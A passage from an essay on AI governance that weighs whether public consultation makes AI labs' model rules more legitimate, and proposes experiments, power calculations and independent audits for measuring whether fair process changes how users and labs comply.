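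*SpecEval* (2025) found differences of nearly 20% between companies in how consistently their models followed the companies' own guidelines. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report such results themselves and explain what they do to make models follow their specifications. The explanations would help outsiders judge whether a company had tried to train its models as promised, which they can't tell from tests of the models' answers alone.

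None of these tests compares rules that had public input with rules that did not. Anthropic made that comparison in a 2023 experiment but did not measure how closely the models followed the rules.

### Do people accept rules more readily after public input?

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI hoped public input would make their rules more legitimate. Huang and colleagues argued that broad agreement among participants made any group less likely to reject the rules. They did not test this with people outside the experiment, and their raters judged the models' answers rather than anyone's right to set the rules. OpenAI called greater legitimacy a key goal of its survey, but warned that its heavy use of AI to process the answers might undermine that legitimacy, because people may find automated steps hard to understand.

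Survey research on other rule-makers suggests that public input could make AI rules seem more legitimate. In the American survey about content moderation panels, people gave higher ratings to panels that represented the country and could discuss the content. Abiri cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that respondents saw even a controversial policy, such as online censorship, as more legitimate when the government followed legal forms. Signs of procedural justice, such as giving people a voice and treating them with respect, had a larger effect than legal forms did.

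A consultation could make people more comfortable with a lab's rules without improving the rules, so greater acceptance does not show that the rules are justified. The same is true of police stops, which people may accept more readily when officers are courteous.

### The case against consultation run by companies

Zalnieriute (2023), in *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, develops this worry into a general criticism of AI governance. Zalnieriute uses "procedural fetishism" to mean relying on procedures to control power that procedures leave intact. Applied to model rules, and combined with a point from Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, the argument runs as follows:

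1. People judge an authority partly by its procedures, as psychologists have found since the 1980s.
2. A company can therefore win acceptance by adding a procedure, even if its important policies stay the same.
3. The company controls the procedure. It chooses the participants and the questions, and decides which answers to adopt.
4. Debate shifts to the details of the procedure, and away from whether the company should have so much power.
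5. Governments feel less pressure to pass binding laws, and the company keeps its power.

The third step comes from Cohen and Suzor, and the AI exercises support it well. OpenAI chose which requests people ranked, and said it was less likely to change rules with higher authority. Anthropic's researchers decided which proposals were irrelevant. None of the exercises let participants decide whether the company should release a model, and none could bind the company, unlike Facebook's old user votes, which in theory could.

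There is less evidence for the other steps. Nobody appears to have measured whether these exercises made the public more accepting of the labs, and most users have probably never heard of the exercises. They also did not stop the EU or California from passing laws on advanced AI, though those laws might have been stricter without them.

Zalnieriute argues that Facebook's Oversight Board, one of the main examples, draws attention to individual decisions and away from the company's business practices. Another example is an advisory council on AI that Google announced in 2019. Google refused to explain how it had chosen a controversial member, and cancelled the council after employees protested.

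Cohen and Suzor do not reject public participation. They argue that people also need ways to challenge a company that the company does not control, and they identify three conditions for this:

- People must be able to organise. OpenAI's participants answered separately, so they could not act together when the company turned down their proposals.
- Different bodies must hold different powers. A lab that writes the rules, trains the model and grades the results faces no check from anyone else.
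- People need independent information. Outside tests such as Rhodes and Singer's provide some, but only about behaviour that researchers can observe from outside.

Meeting these conditions would have drawbacks. Organised groups may represent their most active members rather than users in general, and a lab might have to delay an urgent safety rule while opponents challenged it. Cohen and Suzor accept that the right amount of challenge depends on the system and how people use it.

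### The case for public authorship

Abiri agrees that consultation can become an empty ceremony, but still thinks procedure matters and concludes that better institutions should write the rules. In Abiri's proposal, "public constitutional AI", a body that people already accept as a rule-maker would adopt the rules for important AI systems. This could be a legislature, a regulator or a professional body with public duties, perhaps with help from a citizens' panel. The body would publish its reasons, revise the rules through public procedures and let people challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer.

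Abiri's approach goes further than the labs' exercises. OpenAI published its reasons for turning down two popular proposals, but participants could not appeal. Abiri would require the body that adopted the rules to respond to public proposals and justify any departure from them. The reviewer would also need guaranteed access to the relevant records.

Rhodes and Singer found that company specifications contain a larger share of direct instructions for AI models than laws do. This is another reason to care who writes the specifications. They asked three AI models whether each of about 1,000 rules was something a chatbot could obey or break in a single response or action. In company specifications, 68% of the rules qualified, compared with 32% in laws on AI transparency and 25% in financial conduct rules. Most of the legal rules placed duties on companies instead.

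Having someone else write the rules would probably not satisfy Zalnieriute, who wants to limit the companies' power more directly, including by breaking up and taxing AI companies or turning them into public utilities. The disagreement depends partly on what a public rule-maker could decide. Zalnieriute's objection would still apply to one that could set only the tone of a chatbot's answers, but a rule-maker that could forbid a profitable use of AI would take some power away from the company.

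It is not obvious which body could take on this role. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and national governments. Unlike an American legislature, the assembly would have no existing authority over the labs. However, Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that laws regulating the contents of these documents raise problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

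Abiri also expects people to cooperate more with rules they recognise as legitimate. Tyler makes the same claim, but it hasn't been tested for model specifications. Public authorship, published reasons and appeals would be worth having even if users broke rules as often as before. People have an interest in helping to shape rules that affect what they can learn and say. If a model wrongly refuses to discuss a patient's medication, a published reason can help the patient find the mistake, and an appeal can get the rule corrected.

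## How could the effect of fair process on labs and users be measured?

AI providers could test the effect of fair process on users now, because they already warn people who break their rules and can record what those people do next. Labs are harder to study because there are few of them, a law usually applies to all of them at once, and outsiders can't see most of what they do.

### An experiment on users

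According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company warns users when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy, and may ban them for repeated violations. Users can email the company to dispute a warning, and banned users can fill in an appeal form. A provider could run an experiment on either warnings or bans, but warnings are the better choice because a banned user can't break the rules again on the same account.

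Suppose a provider randomly assigns each user it warns to one of five groups:

| Group | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| A | The usual warning |
| B | The warning and the rule the user broke, with an example |
| C | Everything in B, plus an account of who wrote the rule and whom they consulted |
| D | Everything in B, plus a one-click appeal to a human reviewer |
| E | Everything in B, plus an invitation to comment on the rule |

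If group B breaks fewer rules than group A, knowing the rule helps. Comparing B with C comes closest to isolating the effect of legitimacy, because both groups learn the same rule but only C learns how the company made it. The Facebook message experiment could not separate the effect of legitimacy from the effect of knowing the rule. Group B's message would need neutral text to make it as long as C's.

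The messages also have to be true. If a company's staff wrote a rule without consulting users, the company can't tell group C that it consulted them, and admitting that it didn't might make people less willing to comply. Someone with the power to change the rule must read group E's comments. Every user should keep the existing right to appeal, and group D should get an easier way to use it.

Researchers should compare everyone in group D with everyone in group B, whether or not they appealed. People who appeal probably differ from those who don't, so comparing only those who appealed would bring back a selection effect.

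The provider could also ask a random sample of each group how fair the process was, whether they felt a duty to obey, and how likely the company was to catch another violation. This would test the chain of causes that Nagin and Telep want researchers to demonstrate. If group C complied better but also expected stricter monitoring, deterrence could explain the result.

### Counting repeat violations

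The main outcome would be the share of users who break a rule again within a fixed period, such as 28 days. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) followed repeat offenders for 28 days after automatic moderation deleted a comment, excluding the 24 hours when they could not post.

In the same study, first-time offenders received 0.12 fewer interventions in the week after a deletion, but they also posted 4.6 fewer comments. Some may have broken fewer rules just because they posted less. An AI provider should therefore count separately the users who stay and follow the rules, those who break a rule again and those who leave, much as Zhou and colleagues did on Reddit. Some users will also learn to disguise a forbidden request. To catch this, reviewers who don't know which group a user belongs to could check a random sample of later conversations, if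 the provider's privacy rules allow it.

The groups being compared must all run at the same time, because behavior can change without any intervention. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) found that people's violations in a Reddit debating community rose before moderators removed a comment and fell afterwards. Part of that fall might have happened anyway, because people tend to return to normal after an unusually bad spell.

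Enforcement can also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic later reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Anyone comparing users' behaviour before and after a new message during that time could have mistaken a change in enforcement for an effect of the message.

### How many users the experiment needs

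Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a simple rule for the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here d is the difference the researchers want to detect, and p is the average of the two groups' rates. If the difference is small, they can use the starting rate for p. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level.

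If 10% of warned users normally break a rule again, and the provider wants to detect a fall to 9.5%, it needs

16 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.005² = 57,600 users per group

or 288,000 for all five groups. Halving the difference quadruples the number:

| Repeat violations fall from 10% to | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| 8% | 3,600 |
| 9% | 14,400 |
| 9.5% | 57,600 |
| 9.75% | 230,400 |

In the Twitter survey, users who rated the process one point fairer on a five-point scale were about two percentage points less likely to reoffend. If that link is causal and a message raises the average rating by a quarter of a point, the reoffending rate would fall by about half a percentage point, which is a reasonable target.

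Making several comparisons raises the risk that one will look significant by chance. A stricter 1% significance level would reduce this risk. According to Lehr, the 16 in the formula then becomes 23.5, which brings the total to 423,000 users.

Large AI providers probably have enough users to test the effect of fair process experimentally. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026, although its figures don't include the number of people it warned. Researchers have already run experiments on this scale, such as the two trials with 200,000 Nextdoor users in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026).

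Even a large trial would test only one message over a few weeks, so years of fair treatment might still make a difference even if the trial found no effect. A provider could test the effect of real influence over a rule by letting small groups of customers vote on an optional rule and overriding some of the votes at random, as in the experiment at Brown University.

### Why a few labs can't settle the question

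A regulator could consult three labs about a testing rule and impose the same rule on three others without consulting them. Auditors would then score how well each lab complies. A permutation test compares the gap between the two groups' scores with the gaps from every other way of dividing the labs into two groups. This gives the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, which researchers usually want to be below 0.05.

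There are 20 ways to choose which three of six labs to consult. Only one puts the three highest-scoring labs in the consulted group, and one other puts the three lowest-scoring labs there. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, so the result would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level even if every consulted lab outscored every lab that wasn't consulted.

Ten labs can be divided into five consulted and five unconsulted labs in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Reaching it requires every consulted lab to score higher than every unconsulted lab. If researchers rank the labs by score, the p-value falls below 0.05 only when the consulted lab scores higher in at least 23 of the 25 possible pairings of a consulted lab with an unconsulted one. With 22, the p-value is about 0.056.

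Consulting one lab and comparing it with nine others would be a weak test. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025), a study of one regulated city, gives a formula for the smallest possible p-value, which here would be 1/(9 + 1) = 0.10.

More familiar tests may give smaller p-values, but these can be misleading. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a common test on data with no real effect and 100 units in the comparison group. The test should have given a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so 22% of the time with three treated units and 15% with five.

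Permutation tests avoid this problem if researchers assign the groups at random, but a random draw could easily put the two largest labs in the same group. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), permutation tests perform poorly when the treated groups are systematically larger or smaller than the rest. Legislatures also don't assign laws to labs at random, and labs choose which codes to sign. A small p-value would then show that the groups differed, but not that consultation was the reason.

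### Comparing many duties within each lab

Researchers can learn more from a few labs by studying many duties at each one. In their review of safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave 780 scores and published the quotations and reasoning behind them. A similar study could list every duty in a code, record which ones the drafters had discussed with labs, and check whether each lab complied better with those duties than with the rest.

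Comparing duties within a lab removes the influence of anything that makes the whole lab more compliant, such as a large safety team. For example, a careful lab might comply with 80% of the duties it had discussed and 60% of the rest, while a careless lab complied with 50% and 30%. The careful lab complies more overall, but the gap within each lab is 20 points.

However, drafters may have weakened the duties they discussed, making them easier for labs to keep. Independent engineers could rate how demanding each duty is before seeing how well labs complied, and researchers could then compare similarly demanding duties. Researchers also shouldn't treat the 780 scores as independent, because the same managers influence all of a company's scores.

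### Scoring labs before and after a consultation

Regular scorecards can show how a lab changes over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, using 35 indicators from its previous edition and two new ones. A regulator could have reviewers score the relevant commitments several times before a consultation and several times afterwards.

The biggest problem is separating the effect of fair process from other changes that happen at the same time. A lab's compliance might improve after the EU code because the European Commission gained the power to fine it in August 2026. Scoring the lab on similar duties that were not part of the consultation would help, since the new penalties should affect those too.

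Labs may also recover from a bad period without help. Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2018), in *Heard it Through the Grapevine*, studied American firms that the tax authority had flagged as likely to fall behind on payroll taxes. Of the flagged firms that the authority deliberately left alone, only 28% were still on the list a quarter later. A regulator that consulted labs just after a run of accidents could mistake a similar recovery for an effect of the consultation.

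Reviewers should also keep the original wording of each promise, because otherwise a lab that weakens a promise and then keeps it would appear to have improved. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger limits.

### Comparing chapters of a code

xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU code, so researchers could compare its conduct on safety with its conduct on copyright, and then compare that gap with the gap at labs that signed everything. If xAI kept 60% of the safety duties and 40% of the copyright duties, its gap would be 20 points. If the other labs averaged 70% and 65%, their gap would be 5 points. The difference of 15 points would be an estimate of how much more xAI complied with the chapter it signed.

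This estimate is probably too high, because xAI chose which chapter to sign and may have picked the one it already followed. It also measures the effect of signing, not of fair drafting. The European Commission describes the chapters as separately authored, so researchers could at least ask labs, before they decide whether to sign, how fair each drafting group was, and then see whether the answers predict later conduct. With only one large lab in this position, the result would be more a case study than a statistical test.

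### Randomising how a regulator contacts labs

A regulator can't apply a law to only some labs, but it can meet with labs in random order. Every lab would eventually get a meeting, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison group. The regulator could also vary the form of contact, for example by sending every lab the same written request but inviting only half to discuss it.

Tax authorities already run experiments on how contact affects compliance. *Don't Blame the Messenger* (2015) describes one in Colombia that assigned more than 20,000 taxpayers to a letter, an email, a visit or no contact. In an American experiment, Boning and colleagues randomly assigned 12,172 firms to a letter, a visit from an official or no contact. Visits raised tax payments by an estimated 276% in the following quarter, and letters by 34%. The form of contact can therefore matter a great deal, but a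 visit may work by frightening a firm. To isolate the effect of fairness, an AI regulator should give two groups the same amount of contact and invite only one of them to raise objections.

Spillovers would be the main source of bias. Other clients of the visited firms' tax preparers paid about 2% more, while subsidiaries of visited firms paid 9.3% less. Labs share lawyers and trade associations, so a meeting with one lab could influence another that is still waiting, which would make the meetings look less effective than they are. Labs might also put off compliance until their own meeting, which would make the meetings look more effective than they are.

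The small number of companies is still a problem. The Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30. With 15 in each group, Lehr's rule implies that an experiment could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more. Detecting an effect as small as that of the Gujarat audits, 0.21 standard deviations, would take about 360 companies in each group. A regulator could get more data by randomising each request separately, so that it invited the same lab to discuss some requests but not others.

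### Using audits instead of self-reports

Self-reports could make fair treatment look harmful. Suppose two labs each have ten safety incidents. One trusts its regulator and reports eight, and the other reports three. The first lab would appear less safe because it was more honest. Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie add in *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) that companies are unlikely to report their most serious offences. They also warn that counting training courses measures a company's investment in compliance, not its behaviour.

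Audits are a better measure of compliance only if the auditors are independent. In Gujarat, auditors whom industrial plants had chosen and paid reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent checks found that 59% did (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). An AI regulator could copy the system of independent auditing that the researchers tested there.

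*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests turning a lab's framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one. To check a promise to test models before release, an auditor could look for a dated test report, confirm that the lab released the version it tested, and interview the engineers. Such a review measures compliance but not whether the framework is adequate, so a lab could do well by following weak rules.

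Audits can also change what they measure. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and warn that staff may hold back in interviews. Researchers should therefore audit consulted and unconsulted labs equally often, with little notice, and use auditors who don't know which labs the regulator consulted.

Labs may resist giving auditors enough access, partly for security reasons. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon's cloud business who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports a proposal to grade AI audits by level. The lowest level gives auditors limited access and resembles the outside testing that labs allow now. An auditor at that level could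 test a model but could not see whether managers had ignored an earlier warning about it.
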